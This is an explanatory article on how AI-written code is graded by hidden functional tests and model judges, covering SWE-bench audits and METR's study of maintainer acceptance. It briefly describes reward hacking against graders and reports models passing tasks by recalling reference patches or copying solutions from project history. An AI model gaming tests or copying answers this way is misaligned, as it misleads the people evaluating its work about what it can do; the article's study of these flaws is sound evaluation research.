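# Grading AI-written software with functional tests and with model judges of code quality

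## How do tests and model judges grade code?

A coding agent is a language model with tools for opening and editing a software project's files and running commands. It may take dozens of steps to produce a result, which someone then has to evaluate. Experienced developers can do this by reading the code, but in a survey cited by He, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *From Code to Courtroom*, 84% of software engineering researchers called human evaluation problematic, chiefly because it takes time, money and specialised knowledge. Researchers therefore often use automatic grading instead.

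Most automatic grades for AI-written code come from functional tests or model judges. A functional test is a program that runs the code on chosen inputs and checks whether the result is as expected. A model judge is a language model that reads pieces of code and scores or compares them. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, tests usually check correctness, while a model judge with written criteria assesses overall quality.

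### A grade from tests

SWE-bench, the best-known example of grading by tests, is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced it in *SWE-bench* (2023) and built it from the history of 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each project has a repository, which stores its code and a record of every past change. Users report bugs or request features by opening an issue. A developer with a solution writes a patch, a set of changes to the existing code, and submits it as a pull request. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge the patch into the code or reject it.

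Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's test files. They split each one into a test patch, containing changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path, and a reference patch, containing the rest, which is the human solution. Then they ran the tests before and after applying the reference patch. Tests that went from failing to passing are the fail-to-pass tests, which check whether a solution resolves the issue. Tests that passed both times are the pass-to-pass tests, which check whether existing features still work. They discarded candidates that had no fail-to-pass tests or whose software would not install or run, which left 2,294 tasks.

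The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood just before the human fix. It never sees the tests, which is why people call them hidden tests. Once it has handed in a patch, a script does the following:

1. It resets the repository to its state before the fix and installs the software in an environment that matches that version.
2. It applies the test patch, which adds the hidden tests.
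3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch file is malformed, the script tries to repair it once, and a second failure scores zero.
4. It runs the test files that the test patch touched and records which tests pass.
5. It compares that record with the stored lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.

The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, and a test missing from the record counts as failed. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old test gets no partial credit. A model's benchmark score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, scored 1.96%.

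These verdicts often rest on little evidence. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and its reference patch changes about 15 lines in a single function. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a subset of 500 tasks that human developers had screened for fairness, gives a typical example from the algebra library sympy. The issue reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The new line of test code calls `kernS` on exactly that text and checks that it returns the right expression. The test matches the issue about as closely as a test can, but it covers only one input. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the benchmark also runs only the tests in the files that the test patch changes, so damage elsewhere in the project can go unnoticed.

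### A grade from a model judge

Running code is a nuisance at scale. Each project needs its own working environment, and in SWE-bench the installation and validation stage alone removed roughly half of the candidate tasks. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, give this cost as a main reason for using a model judge, which needs only text. They write its work as

J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q)

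where p is the programming problem, r is the code submitted as a response, q is the question put to the judge, ⊕ stands for whatever method joins these into one prompt, and J is the verdict. He and colleagues add some optional parts to this picture. The judge may also receive a reference solution, and besides its verdict it may return an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The question q can concern whether the code works or how well somebody wrote it, and Jiang and colleagues treat these as separate kinds of judging.

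How well a model judge grades code depends heavily on what it can see. In the cheapest arrangement, it sees only the lines that a patch adds and removes, so it cannot tell whether a new function duplicates one elsewhere in the repository. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes the model that reviews every internal pull request at OpenAI, and reports that a reviewer with access to the whole repository clearly outperforms one that sees only the changes. A judge can also be an agent with tools. OpenAI found that when its reviewer could search the repository and run code, it caught more of the real faults and a larger share of its complaints were justified. The grading toolkit documented in Harbor's *Judge Criteria* offers both a plain model that receives a list of named files and an agent that explores the file system and runs commands. According to the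 manual, the agent is slower and more expensive.

Model judges give their verdicts in several forms. In point-wise judging, the model looks at one solution and scores it, for instance from one to five. It usually writes out its reasoning first, though some judges have an extra output layer trained to produce the score directly. In pair-wise judging, the model sees two solutions to the same problem and picks the better one. It doesn't have to decide what a "four" means, but its answer is only relative, so it picks a winner even when both solutions are broken.

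A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, and the judge marks the solution on each one separately. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), researchers usually put the rubric into the judge's prompt and ask for a number or a yes or no. A rubric can cover all tasks or just one. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues had an agent explore the repository and write criteria specific to the task. A judge then scored candidate patches against those criteria without running any tests.

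The grade a rubric produces depends on how the marks for its criteria are combined. For example, a rubric might cover whether the code works (yes or no, weight 1), how readable it is (1 to 5, weight 2), and how thorough the tests that come with it are (0 to 100, weight 1). The Harbor toolkit rescales every answer to lie between 0 and 1, so a readability mark of 4 becomes (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. With the answers "yes", 4 and 60, the weighted mean is (1 + 2 × 0.75 + 0.6)/4 = 0.775. If the first answer is "no", the mean is still 0.525, even though the code does not work. Harbor's manual also describes a setting that makes the whole grade zero if any required criterion gets a zero. If the judge's reply times out, Harbor records a zero for the affected criteria and logs a warning, so anyone who reads only the total could mistake a network fault for bad code.

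### What counts as code quality

Software engineers have a standard vocabulary for what makes software good. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010, whose 2023 text the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted in *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), divides product quality into nine characteristics. One is functional suitability, which includes giving correct results. Seven more are reliability, security, safety, performance efficiency, flexibility, compatibility with other products, and interaction capability, which is roughly how well people can operate the product. The last is maintainability, the ease with which the people responsible for the software can modify it, and the standard splits it into five parts:

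- modularity: a change to one component does not spread to others;
- reusability: parts of the product can serve in other systems;
- analysability: people can work out what a change would affect, or where a fault lies;
- modifiability: people can change the product without adding defects or making it worse;
- testability: people can design and run an objective test of whether it meets a requirement.

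People who grade AI-written code use "code quality" more narrowly than the standard uses "quality", to mean properties beyond the code's present behaviour, such as readability, fit with the project's conventions and ease of later change. Nearly all of these fall under maintainability. Maintainability affects the people who maintain the product, and it is the only one of the nine characteristics that the standard does not list as influencing the software's primary users.

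Tests measure the other characteristics much better. The standard separates external measures, which come from running or modelling the system, from internal measures, which come from inspecting its static properties. A functional test is an external measure. It can show that a result is correct and, with some effort, that a response arrives within a time limit, that two programs exchange data properly or that a known attack fails. But nobody modifies the code during a test run, so the test can't show whether the code is easy to modify. Measuring that externally would require a second developer, or the same agent on a second task, to change the code, and a record of how the change went. Without that, a grader has to inspect the code and predict how easy it will be to change.

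Model judges and static metrics are two ways to inspect code. A static metric is a number that a program computes from the text of the code without running the code or consulting a model, such as how many branches a function contains or how many lines repeat elsewhere in the project.

### False positives and false negatives

A grader that accepts or rejects solutions can make two kinds of errors. A false positive is a bad solution that it accepts, and a false negative is a good solution that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of bad solutions it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of good solutions it rejects.

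Readers often want to know what share of accepted solutions are bad, but neither rate gives this, because it also depends on how many of the submitted solutions are good. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 10% of good patches and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 20 out of 100 patches are good, it accepts 18 good patches and 8 bad ones, so nearly a third of the accepted patches are bad. If 80 are good, the same grader accepts 72 good patches and 2 bad ones, so under 3% of the accepted patches are bad.

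False positives in tests come mostly from untested inputs, and false negatives mostly from unstated requirements. OpenAI's 2024 announcement gives an example of a false negative from the machine learning library scikit-learn. The issue describes a function that ignores its `copy` setting, but the hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the agent never sees. OpenAI's later audits found many faulty tests in the screened subset (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026) and in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

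A judge that gives scores produces false positives and false negatives only once someone sets a pass mark. Raising the mark reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Judges also add a source of error that a well-built test suite lacks. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) shows that the same code can get a different verdict when the judge reads it again or when the prompt is slightly edited.

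Both definitions assume a standard for what counts as a good solution. If a test suite passes a working but unreadable patch, that result is correct when "good" means "resolves the issue", but it may be a false positive when "good" means "a maintainer would merge this". A grader's error rate is therefore incomplete unless the standard is reported with it.

### Benchmark grades and training rewards

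People average benchmark grades over hundreds of tasks and use them to compare models or to decide on a release. Grading errors can mislead them but don't change the model, and if the errors affect all models equally, the ranking may still be correct.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model can therefore learn to exploit consistent errors in the grader. If a test suite never tries an empty input, training does not reward the model for handling one. If a judge favours long comments, the model will learn to write longer comments. Raising the reward without accomplishing the intended task is called reward hacking.

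Training also needs far more graded tasks than a benchmark does. Jimenez and colleagues published another 19,000 issues with human solutions for training, but did not require each pull request to include tests. A model can learn to imitate these solutions, but the dataset does not supply a test-based reward. Model judges are appealing as a source of reward partly because tasks with working tests are scarce.

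A third use, between these two, is choosing among several candidate patches for the same task. This affects which code gets used but leaves the model unchanged. Raghavendra and colleagues used their rubrics this way on SWE-bench Verified. They scored 54.2% with candidates from the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, and the rubrics beat the strongest alternative by at least 3.5 percentage points across the two models tested.

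### Three patches for one bug

Suppose a website shows search results ten to a page, and a function `page_count(items, per_page)` calculates the number of pages as `items // per_page + 1`, where `//` divides and rounds down. The function correctly gives 3 for 25 results, but it also gives 3 for 20, and a user opens an issue about the empty last page. Elsewhere in the repository, the code that displays "no results found" relies on there always being at least one page.

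There are three hidden tests. One is a fail-to-pass test that checks that 20 results make 2 pages. The other two are pass-to-pass tests, which check that 25 results make 3 pages and that 5 results make 1. Three agents submit patches.

- Patch A returns `max(1, math.ceil(items / per_page))`, which divides, rounds up and never goes below one page.
- Patch B replaces the formula with a loop that takes away ten results at a time, with a special flag for the first page. It also pastes the whole loop into the export module, which used to call `page_count`. It gives the right answer for every input.
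- Patch C returns `math.ceil(items / per_page)`. For a search with no results it gives 0 pages, and the "no results found" message never appears.

| Patch | In truth | Hidden tests | Judge that sees only the changes | Judge with the repository and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct and clean | all pass | can praise its brevity, or mark down the unexplained `max(1, ...)` | can find the code that needs at least one page and see why `max` is there |
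| B | correct but tangled | all pass | can object to the loop, the flag and the pasted copy; may wrongly doubt that it works | can also confirm by running it that the results are right |
| C | clean-looking but wrong for 0 results | all pass (false positive) | may rank it first, as the simplest of the three (false positive) | can catch the fault, if it tries 0 results or reads the display code |

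The entries for the tests are certain, but those for the judges are only possibilities, since a real judge might miss any of these points. Adding a test for a search with no results would make the suite reject patch C. No further test of `page_count` could separate A from B, because the two return the same number for every input. B leaves code debt, which is working code that is harder to build on than it needs to be. It causes trouble when somebody changes how the site counts pages and overlooks the second copy in the export module.

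## How often do tests accept wrong code or reject right code?

A test suite tries only a handful of inputs, so a wrong patch can pass, as patch C showed. Tests can also reject a correct patch because they come from the pull request that fixed the issue. The developers wrote them to check their own fix and had no reason to allow for a different one.

Two tasks from the web framework Django show how tests can accept wrong code or reject right code. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be text, so the reference patch first converts the password to text. The hidden tests only try passwords that are already text, so 25 patches without the conversion pass. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task in which a date-picking widget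 crashes when a request contains a very large year. The issue is only about the crash, but the hidden test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returns the date as the user entered it, as the widget does with other invalid dates, fixes the crash but fails the test.

Aggarwal and Hu point out that it is harder to prove a test too strict than too weak. One wrong patch that passes is enough to prove a test too weak. But when a patch fails, someone has to compare it with an informally worded issue to determine whether the patch is wrong or the test is too strict.

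### Wrong patches that pass

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, a paper for the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first took every patch that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from three agents and ran the project test files that SWE-bench skips. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the reference patch passed. They excluded tests with unstable results and patches that only broke coding conventions.

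| Agent | Accepted patches | Fail the full developer tests | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

A project's own tests are also incomplete, so these figures are a minimum. Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests to expose differences in behavior between accepted patches and the reference patches. The tests revealed differences for 29.6% of the accepted patches. A patch can differ from the reference and still be right, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51 because the issue did not specify the behavior that differed. Extrapolating from the 22, they estimate that about 11% of accepted patches are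 wrong, which inflates success rates by roughly six percentage points.

One of the 22 concerns the algebra library sympy, which does not allow points with imaginary coordinates. In one mode, a bug made it reject ordinary points too. The agent's patch turned off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode, so the patched code accepts ordinary points but also accepts imaginary ones.

Yu and colleagues got a higher figure. They had GPT-5 write tests for the code that each reference patch affects. GPT-5 then wrote faulty variants of the reference patch that still passed, and added tests to catch them. They applied the new tests to 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47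 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

The 19.8% probably overstates the share of wrong patches. A model that sees the reference patch while writing tests can copy its incidental details. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found such tests in 53. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. Their paper calls 53 out of 500 a false negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of right patches rejected. Without those 53 tasks, 1,683 rejections remain, about 15% of the accepted patches. That figure still depends on the researchers' own reading of the other 447 tasks, and many disputes with a reference patch may have no clear answer, as with the 51 undecidable patches in the earlier study.

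Much smaller error rates can still change a ranking. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests, repaired the script that reads the test results, and found 169 wrongly accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified. At the time, Amazon's agent led the runner-up, devlo, by four tasks (55% to 54.2%). Seven of Amazon's accepted patches and three of devlo's turned out to be wrong, which left the two agents tied.

### Right patches that fail

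Human screening does not reliably remove overly strict tests. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three developers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks in 2024. OpenAI later audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six reviewers examined each task, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced implementation details. In another 18.8%, they checked features that the description never mentioned, and another 5.1% had other problems. After the audit, on 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

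For instance, the issue in one task is a request for the diagram tool in pylint, a program that checks Python code, to read type annotations. The test file imports a function, `get_annotation`, whose name does not appear in the issue, so the tests fail to load for any patch that lacks a function with that name. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three issues in a sympy function. The agent receives the text of only one issue, but the tests cover all three.

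The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model found hard, so it overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. The minimum for the whole benchmark is 16%, or about 82 faulty tasks out of 500. Some models also passed tests that should have been close to impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the model's written reasoning shows it remembered from a later version of Django. Models from Anthropic and Google could also recite parts of tasks or reference patches. Overly strict tests therefore favour models that have already seen the answer. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

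Aggarwal and Hu estimated how common overly strict tests are across whole benchmarks. Two model judges from different companies reviewed each task's description and fail-to-pass tests, and a task was flagged as too strict only if both judged that some reasonable, correct fix would fail. On tasks whose status was known from earlier audits and results, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. The pair flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public part of its intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

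Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so the researchers also had a model loosen the flagged requirements and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. After this change, 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed, most of them on five tasks. When the model was allowed to leave these tests unchanged, it changed none of them, but this is not fully independent evidence because the same model was one of the two judges.

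If every newly passing patch were right, each of the top 30 agents would gain between 7 and 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper bound, since a patch may be wrong in the part that the looser test no longer checks. Yu and colleagues corrected the opposite error, accepting wrong patches, on the same benchmark and lowered scores by 14.6 points on average. The two errors partly cancel in an average score, but they affect different tasks and agents. Either correction alone changes the rank of at least 28 of the 30 agents.

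### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* contains 1,865 larger tasks from 41 repositories, and 731 of them are public. Each task comes with a list of requirements and the names of the functions that the hidden tests use, to make the tests fairer. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026, when it gave up SWE-bench Verified. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the public tasks and withdrew the recommendation.

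The audit began with an automated filter, which looked at the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways:

- Investigator agents explored each task's repository, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. They repeated this several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark.
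- Five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30% and sorts the faults into four types. Three types lower scores. Overly strict tests reject working solutions, underspecified prompts leave out requirements the tests enforce, and misleading prompts point the model towards behaviour the tests reject. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading prompt from the OpenLibrary project, where the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two. The fourth type, low-coverage tests, raises scores because incomplete solutions pass.

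The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers called the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Across all the types of fault that the agents assigned, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. The engineers tended to give a task several labels, which OpenAI takes as a sign that its agents were conservative.

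Both reviews probably undercount weak tests, because neither covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrong patch that passes leaves no failure to investigate. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong published the day after OpenAI's February recommendation, reports a smaller audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient, which is consistent with an undercount. One task asks for a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but every test supplies an email address. Another task's tests enforce a bug by expecting the answer "false" when the code checks whether 3 is "not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4.

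The company Datacurve reports 8% false positives (wrong code accepted) and 25% false negatives (right code rejected) from its audit of SWE-Bench Pro's tests. Datacurve has a rival benchmark to promote, but OpenAI's figures also show that wrongful rejections are the more common error.

The best public result on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, even though the benchmark has many faults that should limit how high a model can score. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 of the 731 tasks. Even if all those failures were among the 200 tasks that OpenAI's agents called broken, the model would still have passed 56 broken tasks. By the agents' count, low-coverage tests account for only about 30 of the broken tasks. To pass the others, the model must have guessed what the tests required or found out some other way. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis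 had already dropped the benchmark in June because some models copied the solution from the project's stored history.

### Can better tests fix this?

Tests can be useful even when they contain errors. A test suite takes few resources to run and gives everyone the same result, and *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) says benchmarks rely on success rates for these reasons. Someone who finds a mistake in a test can also trace it to specific lines and fix them. For example, *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a tool whose help text left out one of its options. A patch that adds the option to the text scores zero because the test requires the function `usage()` to return the text, but the function prints it. Anyone can run the test to confirm that one line of its code is at fault.

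OpenAI's audits support part of this defence. The faults were real, reviewers could name them, and agents did much of the searching. But checking tests takes far more work than running them. The first audit took about 5,100 reviews, three for each of 1,699 tasks, and two years later OpenAI needed at least 800 more for the 138 hardest tasks kept after that audit. Repeatability also doesn't help when a test is faulty, because the test rejects the same correct patch every time.

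The most thorough repair so far is *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which started from the same 731 public tasks. An automated audit flagged 387, and engineers revised instructions and tests until about 700 tasks passed it. Two further audits, which also examined failed runs by four agents, flagged 200 tasks. The engineers repaired 68 of these, left 43 unchanged and discarded 89. The released version has 642 tasks, 391 of them with task-specific repairs. In total, about two thirds of the original tasks needed repair or removal, and the later audits flagged many tasks that had passed the first.

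For each repair, a fresh solution written from the edited instructions alone also had to pass the hidden tests. This guards against tests that only the reference patch can pass, but it does not show whether wrong patches pass too, so a repair needs a separate check for that. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) includes examples of tests that were too strict or too lenient. In one task, the tests required a particular internal text format, and three patches passed once that requirement was removed. In another, the tests covered only some of the error types in the problem statement, and a patch that had passed failed when the repair added the rest.

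Writing new tasks from scratch avoids relying on tests that developers wrote to confirm a single patch. Datacurve did this for its benchmark, DeepSWE, and the newsletter article *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks* reports a false positive rate of 0.3% and a false negative rate of 1.1% for its tests. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside support. In selecting tasks with sound tests, the researchers kept 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks but only 342 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731. They also removed tasks that were too easy, so test quality explains only part of the gap.

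Models can write extra tests cheaply. Yu and colleagues spent about $5 for each task on which their new tests caught a wrong patch. Lu and colleagues had 12 coding agents write tests for 619 tasks and ran the tests on 82,579 patches. A set of tests was fully successful if it failed on the original bug, passed the reference patch, accepted every right patch and rejected every wrong one. The best agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved this on 9.2% of tasks. Its tests rejected 88.6% of wrong patches on average but accepted only 50.2% of right ones. Tests by Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 74.1% of wrong patches and accepted 76.5% of right ones, but were fully successful on fewer tasks.

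Those percentages treat the benchmarks' official tests as correct, which is sometimes unfair to the model. In one task, the web server Caddy fails to start when its configuration lists several default addresses. The issue doesn't specify whether the order of the addresses matters or whether an empty list should produce an error message. The official tests check the order but don't require the error message. The model's test ignores the order, so it accepts a patch that the official tests reject, and it requires the error message, so it rejects a patch that they accept.

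## Would maintainers merge code that passes the tests?

A maintainer may decline to merge a patch even if it does everything the issue asks. Maintainers have to look after the code they merge, so they also consider how readable it is, whether it fits the project and what else it affects. The most direct evidence on how often they decline such patches comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, published in March 2026, METR had active maintainers review patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified.

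### METR's blind review

METR recruited four maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The AI-written patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 of the human reference patches.

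METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the repository as it stood when the issue was open, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub as they would any pull request. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. The projects' usual automatic checks do not run on such old code, so METR told the reviewers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them not to object to missing tests, because the agents had not been told to write good ones. For each patch, the maintainer accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had progressed towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

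The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that matching the human rate gives a score of 100%. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its normalised score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their normalised scores from maintainers and 34.9 points higher than their raw ones. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied a maintainer on about 23%, or 33% after normalisation. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40% of the patches that passed the tests. Press reports of the study differ because some use the raw figures and others the normalised ones. LeadDev's *AI generated code passes far more automated tests than human*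 reports that maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of test-passing patches, depending on the model, while The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* puts the share at about half.

These calculations count every patch that failed the tests as one a maintainer would reject. METR checked this assumption on the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests. But it did not choose those patches at random, and later audits found many overly strict tests in this benchmark, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

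It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' scores, but the standard error is 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. It also depends heavily on which patches go into the calculation:

| Patches included | Average gap (points) | Growth of the gap (points a year) | Standard error of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
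| All, normalised | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All, not normalised | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Without GPT-5, normalised | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only, normalised | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only, normalised | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only, normalised | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

METR left out GPT-5 in one version because it was the only one of the five models that was not state of the art on this benchmark at release. The tests give higher scores than the maintainers do in all six versions, but the gap seems to have shrunk in scikit-learn. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so their figures may reflect one person's standards as much as the project's.

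METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant maintainers would merge the code. Both estimates are unstable because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length, but the difference between them is large.

### Maintainers disagree about human code too

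The projects had merged all 47 human patches, yet METR's reviewers rejected about 15 of them. The reviewers rarely thought these patches were bad. On average, they rated the human patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, with about 85% of the patches rated at 80% or more. METR concludes that personal judgment matters a good deal when a patch is close to mergeable. The projects' standards may also have changed since they merged the patches.

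Dividing by 68% corrects for this only if reviewers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. It also doesn't correct for reviewers sometimes accepting patches they should have rejected, which would make the normalised scores too high. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the normalised gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. METR's standard errors don't include this uncertainty.

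METR also recalculated the scores with a more lenient pass mark, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Most human patches meet that standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores. This suggests that fussiness over final details does not explain the gap.

The 68% also matters for model judges, because researchers often validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts. A judge that accepted all 47 human patches would agree fully with the projects' original decisions but match METR's reviewers only 68% of the time. That number alone might make the judge look poor, even though the original maintainers matched the reviewers no more often. A judge's agreement with people therefore means little without a figure for how often people agree with each other. METR's study does not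 provide that figure for two reviewers working at the same time, because it split the scikit-learn patches between the two maintainers reviewing them.

This kind of noise affects averages less than single decisions, because unlucky rejections and lucky acceptances partly cancel out over 265 patches. Maintainers' decisions can therefore show that one group of patches is worse than another, but a single decision is much weaker evidence of whether a particular patch is good or bad.

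### Why the maintainers said no

METR grouped the rejections by their main reason. Some patches did not properly fix the issue, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were poorly written, for instance because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A few rejections had no recorded reason.

Maintainers reject some patches that pass the tests because the code is poorly written, and others because the patch fails to fix the issue or breaks another feature. Only the first kind of rejection concerns code quality. The patches in the second group are false positives, like those that Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found by adding tests.

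In the earlier studies, an estimated 11% to 20% of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. If METR's reviewers had rejected all such patches and accepted the rest at the same 68% rate as human ones, they would have accepted 54% to 61% of the test-passing patches. They accepted about 40%. On these assumptions, wrong behaviour explains between a quarter and a half of the shortfall from 68%, and code quality explains most of the rest. The studies looked at different agents, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

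The balance also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet satisfied maintainers much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its test-passing patches failed to fix the issue. A benchmark that reports only test results would show clear progress from 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, since many more patches passed, but maintainers saw little progress because they rejected those patches for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made most of its gains on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

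METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a pull request after review. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the quality complaints. The study covers only one benchmark and one harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. The reviewers may also have recognised some human patches, which were already part of their projects, or guessed from the style that a model had written a patch.

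### A smaller study of harder tasks

METR (2025) ran a similar comparison on larger tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two big open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to complete the tasks and had changed over 500 lines, compared with about 17 lines for the human patches in the 2026 study.

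The agent passed the hidden tests on 38% of the tasks. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the true acceptance rate for test-passing patches could still be as high as about one half.

All four patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, two had other quality problems, and one had a fault in its core behaviour. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a patch mergeable, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task. It calls these estimates very rough.

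One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting characters such as emoji, which computers often store in several parts. The agent's version passed 26 test cases and behaves correctly. But it is longer than the human version, checks its inputs unnecessarily, and uses new code to count characters when the library already has a function for that. METR estimated that fixing it would take 15 minutes, including adding the missing tests and documentation.

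In the 2025 study, a patch failed if it lacked adequate tests or documentation, while in the 2026 study METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. That difference, together with the size of the tasks and the strictness of the two projects, could explain much of the gap between acceptance rates of zero and 40%.

### Why real projects reject agents' pull requests

Outside experiments, maintainers often turn down agents' work for reasons that have little to do with the code. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, collected 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents and found that projects had merged 71%. The rate was 84% for documentation but 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. They then took 600 of the unmerged pull requests and looked for the main reason in each case:

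- no person had meaningfully reviewed the pull request (38%);
- another pull request already did the same work (23%);
- the change failed the project's automatic checks or tests (17%);
- the project did not want the feature (4%);
- the implementation was incorrect (3%) or incomplete (2%).

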